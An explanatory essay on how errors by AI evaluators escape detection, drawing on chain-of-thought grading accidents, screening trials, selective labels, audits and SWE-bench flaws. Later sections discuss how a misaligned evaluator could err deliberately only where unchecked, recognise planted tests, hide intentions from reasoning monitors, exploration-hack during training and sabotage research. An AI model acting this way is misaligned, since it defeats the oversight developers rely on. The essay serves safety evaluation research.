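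Small samples wouldn't have caught every error. Anthropic had already found a separate error that exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 episodes has only a 1% chance of including an affected one, and reaching a 95% chance requires about 30,000 episodes. Redwood proposes an automatic test that could cover that many. It would change only the reasoning in a finished episode and check whether the reward changes. Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic for not building checks like this after the first error. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety claims relied little on reading the models' reasoning, so protecting that reasoning hadn't been a top priority.

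In the same essay, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then found that it had made the same kind of mistake. A later Redwood essay, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, explains that OpenAI found it by scanning past runs with a system it had built to detect training on reasoning automatically. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Redwood's earlier praise was reasonable on the evidence it had, since OpenAI's models often wrote openly about their intention to misbehave. Only a check of the training process could show that some graders had been reading the models' reasoning.

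Similar reviews of old records have uncovered other faults. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz describes a test in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Sometimes there are no records to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on conversations with about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. If only one in a million of the 133 million exchanges should have been blocked, 133 got through, and without logs it is hard to find out which.

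### What OpenAI could learn about the damage

Once OpenAI knew about the fault, it investigated whether the models' reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It had three main pieces of evidence:

- Graders that could see the reasoning gave scores close to those of graders that couldn't.
- A "monitorability score", which measures how well a monitor can detect various behaviours by reading a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
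- In separate experiments, OpenAI rewarded or punished models' reasoning on purpose, and the amounts it tried weren't enough to change various properties of that reasoning. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining concern was about rare effects. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen in only 15 of every million training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without losing it, and the monitorability score would stay the same because nothing else about its reasoning had changed.

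OpenAI's comparison of graders wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a small effect from seeing the model's reasoning. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of cases even if neither could see the reasoning, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing it. A 1% effect might not matter in an ordinary experiment, but a large model trains on so many episodes that a weak, consistent pressure can add up. The reviewer found the deliberate experiments convincing for the properties they tested, but thought rare mentions of bad intentions might respond to training differently.

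OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer's personal estimate was a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed this kind of statement, and nobody outside OpenAI has the data to improve that estimate much. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but the reviewer concludes that a reader who distrusts the company still has no reason to be convinced.

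If the accident did suppress such statements, developers lost a warning they would have had if they had found the fault earlier. They can retrain the model, but they may have little reason to if its reasoning looks harmless. The reviewer also notes that companies train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, so new models could learn to leave out such statements too. On the public evidence, the accident probably did little harm at OpenAI, but its effect on Anthropic's models, which had a larger share of affected episodes, is still unknown.

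### A trial designed to find late errors

Medical researchers often know that errors will take years to appear and can design a study to wait for them. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for AI in breast cancer screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned women between April 2021 and December 2022, 53,043 to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan.

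According to Lund University, the AI gave each woman's scan in the AI group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them. A score that was too low could therefore remove the second radiologist, who might have caught a tumour.

When a radiologist misses a cancer in screening, the error is discovered only when the tumour causes symptoms or another examination finds it. The woman has been given a clear result, and the trial can't biopsy every woman who gets one. False alarms are discovered sooner, because a healthy woman who is called back has further tests that soon show she has no cancer.

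The researchers therefore counted interval cancers. In the trial's main report in *The Lancet* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), these are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. Some of these tumours began growing after the scan, so not all are misses. But random assignment should have spread the new tumours about evenly between the two groups, which makes the comparison fair.

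HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was at least not much worse than standard screening, and it met that criterion. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups.

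AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, without more false positives. A reader could easily have concluded then that the AI group had far fewer missed cancers.

The follow-up supports a more modest conclusion. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group. The AI group thus had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Screening with AI may also have found some cancers that would otherwise have been found in the next round, and some that would never have caused illness. Even the higher sensitivity depends mostly on the extra detections. With 93 interval cancers, as in the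 other group, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

The trial had to be large because only about 1.7 women in 1,000 had an interval cancer. With 5,000 women in each group, there would have been eight or nine cases per group, too few to compare. The results appeared three years after the last women joined. Few AI developers could wait that long, since they would have replaced the evaluator several times by then.

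### When an early sign misleads

When the final outcome takes a long time to appear, researchers usually measure something that appears earlier and seems to predict it. In medicine this is called a surrogate outcome, and cancers detected at screening are one example. A well-known heart trial shows how badly a surrogate can fail.

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed, so by that early measure the treatment worked in everyone who remained. They then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo.

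Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

| | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths from arrhythmia** | 43 | 16 |
| **Other cardiac deaths** | 17 | 5 |
| **Deaths from other causes** | 3 | 5 |
| **All deaths** | 63 | 26 |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%. The extra beats did predict death, but removing them would not necessarily prevent it. They may have been largely a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could themselves provoke fatal rhythms, an effect that counting extra beats didn't capture.

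An AI evaluator can fail in the same way. Suppose the online shop judges two AI code reviewers by how many of the changes they approve have to be reverted within a week. Each reviewer approves 1,000 changes:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad changes that crash within a week** | 10 | 2 |
| **Bad changes that slowly corrupt data** | 10 | 14 |
| **Total cost, at $1,000 per crash and $10,000 per slow fault** | $110,000 | $142,000 |

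B has a fifth as many early reverts and fewer bad changes overall, but it does more harm. This could easily happen if the shop trained B on past reverts, because B would have learned to catch the faults people notice quickly.

### What would justify an early proxy

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates in 1989. Once researchers know a patient's result on the early measure, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the final outcome. For an AI evaluator, write *Y* for the eventual harm from an accepted item, *S* for its result on the early measure and *Z* for the evaluator that accepted it. The condition is

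*P*(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*Y* | *S*)

The shop's measure fails this test. Among changes that survive the first week, about 1.0% of those approved by reviewer A are bad, compared with 1.4% of those approved by reviewer B, so the chance that a surviving change is bad still depends on who approved it.

Nobody can check the condition without some late outcomes. The shop could follow a random sample of each reviewer's approved changes for several months, including changes that caused no early trouble, and have engineers look for faults that are slow to appear. The sample has to be large enough for the stakes, and when errors are rare and serious, that again means thousands of cases.

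Evidence from several evaluators is better than evidence from one. If the shop has followed ten past versions of its reviewer, it can check whether the versions with fewer early reverts also did less harm in the end. A correlation between the early measure and harm across individual changes isn't enough, just as extra heartbeats predicted which patients would die but not how the drugs would affect deaths. Even if the early measure predicted harm well across past versions, it may stop doing so once the shop trains a reviewer to do well on it, so the shop needs to keep following some changes to the end.

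OpenAI's monitorability score is also an early proxy for a later outcome, whether monitors will catch a model that really intends harm. Redwood objects that training could make this less likely without changing the score. OpenAI could test the objection by training models that occasionally reveal a bad intention in their reasoning, having a grader penalize those statements, and checking whether the score falls when the statements disappear. OpenAI has published data and code for many of the tests behind the score, so outside researchers could try this on smaller models.

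## Errors that never come to light

Following approved changes for several months would reveal the shop's slow faults, because corrupted data eventually causes trouble that an engineer can trace. Other wrong verdicts leave no such trail. An error can stay silent for four reasons:

- The verdict prevents the test that would expose it. If a reviewer rejects a good code change, the change never runs, so nobody sees that it would have worked.
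- Nobody checks, although a check would reveal the error.
- Someone checks, but the checker makes the same mistake as the evaluator.
- There is no later fact to check against, as with some value judgments.

### Verdicts that prevent their own test

A judge deciding bail releases some defendants and jails others. The court later learns which of the released defendants committed another crime or missed their trial, but it never learns what the jailed ones would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. A label is a record of the right answer for a case, and here the judge's decision determines which cases get one.

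The online shop's AI reviewer has the same problem. Suppose three versions of it judge the same 1,000 changes, of which 100 are bad. As before, accepting a bad change costs $1,000 and rejecting a good one costs $10.

| | Lenient | Strict | Very strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good changes accepted** | 880 | 700 | 100 |
| **Bad changes accepted** | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| **Bad share of accepted changes** | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
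| **Good changes rejected** | 20 | 200 | 800 |
| **Total cost of errors** | $20,200 | $7,000 | $8,000 |

The shop sees outcomes only for accepted changes, so it knows only the first three rows. On that record, the reviewer appears to improve each time it gets stricter, and it would look perfect if it rejected everything. Moving from lenient to strict does save money, because bad changes are so expensive, but the shop can't tell that moving from strict to very strict loses money.

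The problem gets worse if the shop trains its next reviewer on these verdicts and counts every rejected change as bad, because the new reviewer will learn to repeat the old false rejections. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study a medical version, in which untested patients are labeled healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend even fewer tests for women.

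In medicine, as with breast screening, the errors that go unnoticed are usually missed illnesses. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 how these unnoticed errors distort a test's measured accuracy, an effect known as verification bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 170 flagged patients and a tenth of the other 830, which reveals two of the 20 missed illnesses. The test detected 80 of the 82 illnesses among patients who had a biopsy, or 98%, but only 80% of the illnesses among all 1,000 patients.

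The analyst can correct for this by counting each unflagged patient who had a biopsy as ten patients, which restores the 20 missed illnesses to the total. This works only if the doctors chose those patients at random or used information the analyst also has.

### Heart models that ranked patients backwards

If doctors use information that a model never sees, the model can learn the reverse of the truth. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this in models meant to detect a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm the loss of blood flow only with an invasive procedure, which few patients have.

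Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone the procedure, to predict which of them would then need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770 on patients who had the procedure. On patients who had no such tests, their AUROCs for predicting serious heart events in the next 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478. This is worse than guessing, so the patients they rated as safer tended to be in more danger.

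In an invented example, doctors order further tests for most patients with an abnormal ECG, but for patients with a normal ECG they do so only when something else worries them, such as chest pain.

| | Abnormal ECG | Normal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| **All patients** | 1,000, of whom 300 are ill (30%) | 1,000, of whom 50 are ill (5%) |
| **Tested** | 900, of whom 270 are ill (30%) | 95, of whom 45 are ill (47%) |
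| **Untested** | 100, of whom 30 are ill (30%) | 905, of whom 5 are ill (0.6%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG predicts higher risk, which is correct for those patients but badly wrong for everyone else.

The study used different outcomes for the two groups, and some of the heart events had other causes, so the fall in AUROC doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. But models trained on particular diagnoses support the explanation. One trained to detect fully blocked arteries, which usually show on an ECG, scored 0.709 on untested patients. Another, trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. Of the untested patients it rated safest, 34.3% had a serious event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those it rated most at risk. An AI code reviewer trained only on changes that engineers chose to investigate could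 go wrong in the same way, and tests on other investigated changes wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Learning only from accepted items

In 2000, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long analysed a problem they called apple tasting, in which a learner receives the correct answer only for the items it accepts. The learner tastes or discards each apple. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals what the apple was like. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a spam filter, whose users seldom check the messages it blocks.

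Suppose that a learner told the truth about every item would make at most *M*₊ false acceptances and *M*₋ false rejections. Over *T* items, an apple taster can keep its expected number of mistakes to at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

It does this by sometimes tasting an apple that it expects to be rotten, with probability *q*. Each mistaken belief that leads to false rejections then causes 1/*q* of them on average before a taste corrects it, so there are about *M*₋/*q* false rejections in all. The extra tastes add at most *qT* mistakes. The total is smallest when *q* is √(*M*₋/*T*), which gives the second term.

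If both limits are 10, a learner with full information makes at most 20 mistakes, however many items it judges. An apple taster may make about 640 mistakes in 10,000 items and 6,300 in a million. Its error rate falls, but only because it keeps accepting a few items it predicts are bad. Raman and colleagues prove that for some kinds of rule, no learner can avoid mistakes that grow with the square root of the number of items, even when the labels contain no errors.

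A learner can make fewer mistakes if it chooses what to examine. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner pick the order of the items, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview. The number of mistakes then stops growing or grows very slowly for some kinds of rule, but still grows roughly with the square root of the number of items for others.

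Accepting items that look bad is a dangerous way to learn if one of them could do irreparable harm. Often someone can get the same information without the risk by examining a rejected item without releasing it.

### Random audits

Suppose an evaluator has rejected 9,000 items. Auditors draw 300 of them at random and find that 12 were good. That is 4%, so the evaluator has probably rejected about 360 good items in all. The 95% uncertainty interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%, or roughly 210 to 620 items. Halving its width would require auditing about four times as many items.

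Auditors have to check a random sample of rejections. If they look only at rejections that someone has appealed, they learn nothing about the authors who gave up. They can check borderline cases more often, as long as they weight the results to correct for it. For example, if they check one in ten borderline rejections and one in a hundred confident ones, they should count each error they find as ten in the first group and a hundred in the second.

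The estimate also depends on the auditors' accuracy. If they wrongly overturn 2% of correct rejections, about six of the 12 errors are the auditors' mistakes, and the evaluator has rejected about 180 good items instead of 360. If they never overturn a correct rejection but recognise only half of the wrong ones, the evaluator has rejected about 720.

Sometimes an audit is impossible. Nobody can find out, for example, what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences in strictness between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, the defendants whom lenient judges release include people whom stricter judges would have jailed, so their records help researchers see what the extra strictness achieves. A company could likewise assign cases at random to AI evaluators of different strictness, at least where a false acceptance is tolerable.

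### Planted cases

Random audits rarely find rare errors. Testers can instead mix items whose correct verdict they know into the evaluator's ordinary cases, as Anthropic did with its planted dangerous commands. If one incoming item in 1,000 is bad, planting 300 bad items tests the evaluator on about as many bad items as 300,000 ordinary cases would. However, the result applies only to the kinds of bad item the testers thought of, and an AI evaluator may behave differently if it recognises a planted case.

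Anthropic's search for real break-ins by its models shows how hard it is to find rare errors. A review of its records found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent helped find the transcripts to scan and missed a set. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

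Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The known incidents tested the search as planted cases would, but there were only four. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and more often if its designers had those incidents in mind. Randomly auditing the other 472 million transcripts would hardly help. Even if an audit of 30,000 found no incidents, there could still be up to about 47,000 among the rest.

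Neither method can find an error that the people using it don't recognise. If the auditors believe a flawed proof is correct, they will count its acceptance as a correct verdict. Testers also can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody knows about.

### SWE-bench Verified

For a year and a half, AI developers measured their models with tests that rejected many correct answers. The tests belong to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change is right. The tests' errors went unnoticed because people tend to blame the model when it fails a problem, so few check whether its answer was correct. These tests are ordinary programs, but errors by AI evaluators can go unnoticed for the same reason.

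OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after trying to remove bad problems. It had started with 1,699, and three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, which comes to 82:

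- In 49, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.
- Seven had other flaws.

A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the tests may explain much of what looked like a slowdown in progress. Other errors made scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Its reasoning on one of them included a detail that the tests required but the description left out. It had apparently remembered the detail from the software's release notes.

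OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. Choosing problems this way is an efficient way to look for tests that reject correct answers, but it finds few tests that accept wrong ones, because models usually pass those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This audit did find tests that let incomplete solutions pass. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one. They formed their own view before reading the automated analysis, which reduces the risk of repeating its mistakes. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, so any flaws the filter missed probably stayed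 hidden. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 tasks would have given an estimate of how many flaws it missed.

The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. In a parallel review, where AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final judgment, the figure was 4.1%. Some of the difference may come from the engineers being too strict, but the agents may also tend to overlook this kind of flaw.

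### Checkers that make the same mistakes

When another AI audits an evaluator, the audit counts a wrong verdict as correct if both make the same mistake. If the auditor makes no other errors,

*measured error rate* = *true error rate* × *share of errors the auditor does not repeat*

If an evaluator is wrong on 5% of cases and the auditor repeats 80% of those errors, the audit will show an error rate of 1%. If a new version makes just as many errors but the auditor repeats 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%.

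*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The study's measure counts only agreement beyond that level. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for those models' actual accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so audits by AI judges may get worse as AI improves.

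Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more recent finding that nine leading models provide only about two independent votes also suggests that models tend to make the same errors.

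The essay *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* warns about judges whose instructions closely resemble those that produced the answer. Such a judge has the same blind spots as the system it grades, so the scores are high and nobody sees a reason to investigate. The essay recommends that human experts list the information a good answer must contain, and that the model only check whether each item is present. This gives the judge knowledge it may lack, but it works only if the experts write the list themselves. If they just approve an AI's draft, the AI's omissions may survive.

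### Judgments with no later fact

Some verdicts have nothing to check against, even in principle. Suppose an AI grader consistently prefers blunt replies to gentle ones when users describe a bereavement. No later event will prove it wrong the way a crash proves a code reviewer wrong. Auditors can compare its verdicts with their own, but if the auditors disagree with one another, the comparison measures how popular the grader's taste is as much as whether it errs.

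Researchers can still check parts of the judgment. If the grader's verdict rests on the claim that blunt replies help people recover sooner, they could test that claim. If the verdict changes when only the user's name changes, the grader is flawed, whatever one thinks of bluntness. The rest of the judgment is a choice about what to value. If nobody makes that choice openly, the grader's preference can spread to every model trained on its scores without anyone recording an error.

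### Evaluators that err on purpose

If errors are accidents, an evaluator's error rate on a random sample is a good guide to its error rate elsewhere. But an evaluator could also err on purpose. Suppose training has given an AI evaluator a goal its developer didn't intend, such as protecting other models from being shut down, and the evaluator can predict which of its verdicts people will check. It could get all of those right and pass dangerous models only where it expected no check. Its measured error rate would then be zero, however many of its other verdicts were wrong.

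Unpredictable audits help against schemes that rely on many errors. If auditors check a random 1% of verdicts and recognise every error, 500 deliberate errors have only a 0.7% chance of all escaping. But a single deliberate error has a 99% chance of escaping, and one may be enough if the harm is irreparable.

Even an error that auditors find may look like an accident. Suppose an evaluator gets 500 of 100,000 verdicts wrong by accident. Twenty more errors, made deliberately, would raise its error rate from 0.50% to 0.52%. No ordinary audit could detect that difference, but all twenty could fall on the most dangerous items. Because an error rate counts every error equally, a proposed safety case for AI debate assumes that errors fall where they do the most harm.

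Planted cases don't solve the problem if the evaluator can recognise them. The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar objection to Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Opus 4, asking whether a deceptive model would have produced the same results. He doubted that the model was deceptive, but said little of this doubt came from the tests.

The objection is about how much a good test result should change our estimate of the chance that a model is deceptive. Suppose that chance is 2% before testing, and an honest model would pass the tests 95% of the time. If a deceptive model would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception only to about 1.9%. If a deceptive model would pass half the time, a pass lowers it to about 1.1%.

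Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The report bases the claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how the current models were trained, and direct assessments of them. According to the report, each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

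Together, the lines of evidence can support the judgement "very unlikely" only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Models' ability to hide their aims could undermine at least two of them, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models would also look reassuring if those models had hidden their aims. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find than it expects.

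Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

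The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so METR judged the company's argument and did not test its models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much harm in secret, there is less reason for reassurance with each more capable model. A low measured error rate wouldn't reveal when models had gained that ability, because a model that could hide its deliberate errors would also have a low measured rate.

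## Low-stakes settings and errors that retraining can correct

A single deliberate error may escape every audit, but it can do serious harm only where a single verdict matters a great deal. Often no single verdict matters that much. If an AI approves small refunds, for example, nobody loses much from one mistake, and the developer can retrain the model before the mistakes add up. In 2021 Paul Christiano formally defined this kind of situation so that researchers could study how to train an AI well without also having to prevent sudden disasters.

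### Christiano's definition

Since no small number of decisions matters much in a low-stakes setting, people care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that one decision can cost compared with another, assuming that the AI makes every later decision well.
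- *k* is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. The developer can train on everything up to decision *t* before the AI makes decision *t* + *k*.
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

An aligned model, in this context, is one that tries to do what its developers want. The goal is for the AI's total utility, the value of everything that results from its decisions, to fall short of an aligned model's by at most

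*O*(ρ*k*√*T*)

where *O* means that the shortfall may be some constant multiple of this amount.

Suppose the online shop lets an AI approve refunds of up to $50, and the AI makes 1,000 more decisions before retraining corrects a mistake. Then ρ is $50, *k* is 1,000, and the shop can lose at most ρ*k*, or $50,000, before the correction. A shop with sales of $50 million a year can afford that. If the AI could also delete the order database, ρ might be the value of the whole company, and a single decision could cause that loss before any retraining, however frequent.

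The average shortfall per decision is ρ*k*/√*T*, which halves only when the number of decisions quadruples. Ignoring the constant, the shop's bound after a million refunds is $50 per refund, which guarantees nothing because no refund can cost more than that. After 100 million refunds it is $5. If the shop retrains ten times as often, the bound is $5 after the first million. Christiano's target is looser than it needs to be. The bounds on total shortfall that Joulani and colleagues proved for delayed feedback often grow only with √(*kT*), which gives about $1.60 per refund after a million refunds at the original schedule.

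### Why average performance is enough

Christiano's argument starts by splitting the total loss into losses from single decisions. Suppose the shop would end up with $100 if an aligned model made all three decisions. If the real AI makes the first decision and an aligned model makes the other two, the shop ends up with $98. If the real AI makes the first two, the shop still ends up with $98, and if it makes all three, $95. The total loss of $5 is the sum of the losses from the three decisions, which are $2, $0 and $3, and none of these can exceed ρ.

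The developer can therefore train the AI to reduce the loss on each decision as it comes. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that lowers its loss. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no dips above the lowest point, total regret provably grows only with √*T*.

In a low-stakes setting, the developer doesn't have to anticipate every difficult case. When a new kind of refund fraud appears, the AI may approve all of it at first. But the developer trains on the cases that arise, so if one round of retraining is enough, each new kind of fraud costs at most $50,000.

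The argument assumes that the AI can't interfere with its retraining or seize resources faster than people can respond. It also assumes that the training signal correctly measures the loss from each decision and that training finds a good model. The last assumption has a known gap, because a neural network's loss isn't convex and so the √*T* guarantee doesn't apply. Christiano replies that failing to find the best model should limit aligned and unaligned models about equally, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He calls this argument heuristic and says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

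In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said he prefers to assume low stakes because that assumption describes the setting where the AI works rather than the AI itself. Researchers who assumed instead that an AI adopts whatever goal they train it on could design methods that rely on that assumption to solve all the hard parts of the problem. He also said that good average performance doesn't rule out an AI that, in one decision out of every quadrillion, starts trying to kill everyone. No realistic amount of testing would reveal such decisions.

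Christiano doubts that anyone can measure the loss from each decision, since the best choice may depend on facts that take years to emerge. Waiting for those facts would make *k* enormous. He would settle for an AI that does as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. In practice, that means training the AI on someone's prediction of how a decision will turn out.

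He also warns that low stakes don't make an AI safe. A world could have so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, and still get steadily worse if people can't understand the steps. Retraining wouldn't help, because nobody would mark any of the steps as a mistake.

### A safety case for an AI researcher

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked out how a developer might use Christiano's argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The danger considered here is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Much of the evidence the safety case would need doesn't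 exist yet.

The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, doing work that might take people one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code, and it would need its own safety case.

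The developers train the agent through debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue about an answer, a judge decides which is right, and the winner receives the reward. Suppose one model claims that a new training method makes chatbots more truthful, and the other replies that the improvement comes entirely from one faulty test. The judge can then examine that test without evaluating the whole project. In the sketch, the judge is an AI that imitates human judges, so an AI evaluator supplies the training signal.

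Buhl and colleagues build the safety case on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

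The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might never mention a flaw that it would rather people didn't know about. The sketch requires evidence that the models aren't passing up rewards in this way, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get it. A complete solution may be almost as hard as alignment. For example, an AI could know a password that anyone can check but that no realistic amount of trial and error would make it reveal. To ensure that it revealed everything of this kind, we would have to ensure that it tried to tell people what it knows.

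The third claim is Christiano's argument. Debate judges every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain the agent every *k* steps with the same rewards as before. An agent that behaved well only because it was being trained would never reach a point where it could safely stop behaving well.

### Counting bad actions

The fourth claim depends on *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues don't know which errors the judge will miss, so they assume the worst case, in which the agent is trying to do harm and uses every error to do as much harm as it can. The developers must then show that an agent with error rate ε is very unlikely to make *Z* errors before the data centre is reset.

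The sketch gives no figures, but an invented case shows how the argument works. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and ε is 0.001, it makes ten errors on average. If the errors are independent, these are the chances that it makes at least *Z* of them:

| Bad actions needed for sabotage (*Z*) | Chance of at least that many errors in a session |
|---|---|
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
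| 50 | Less than one in a quintillion |

The argument is extremely strong if sabotage takes fifty bad actions but worthless if it takes five. Between those numbers, its strength depends on how many sessions are run. A 0.3% chance that a session has twenty errors may sound acceptable, but at two sessions a day, the chance of at least one such session in a year is about 92%.

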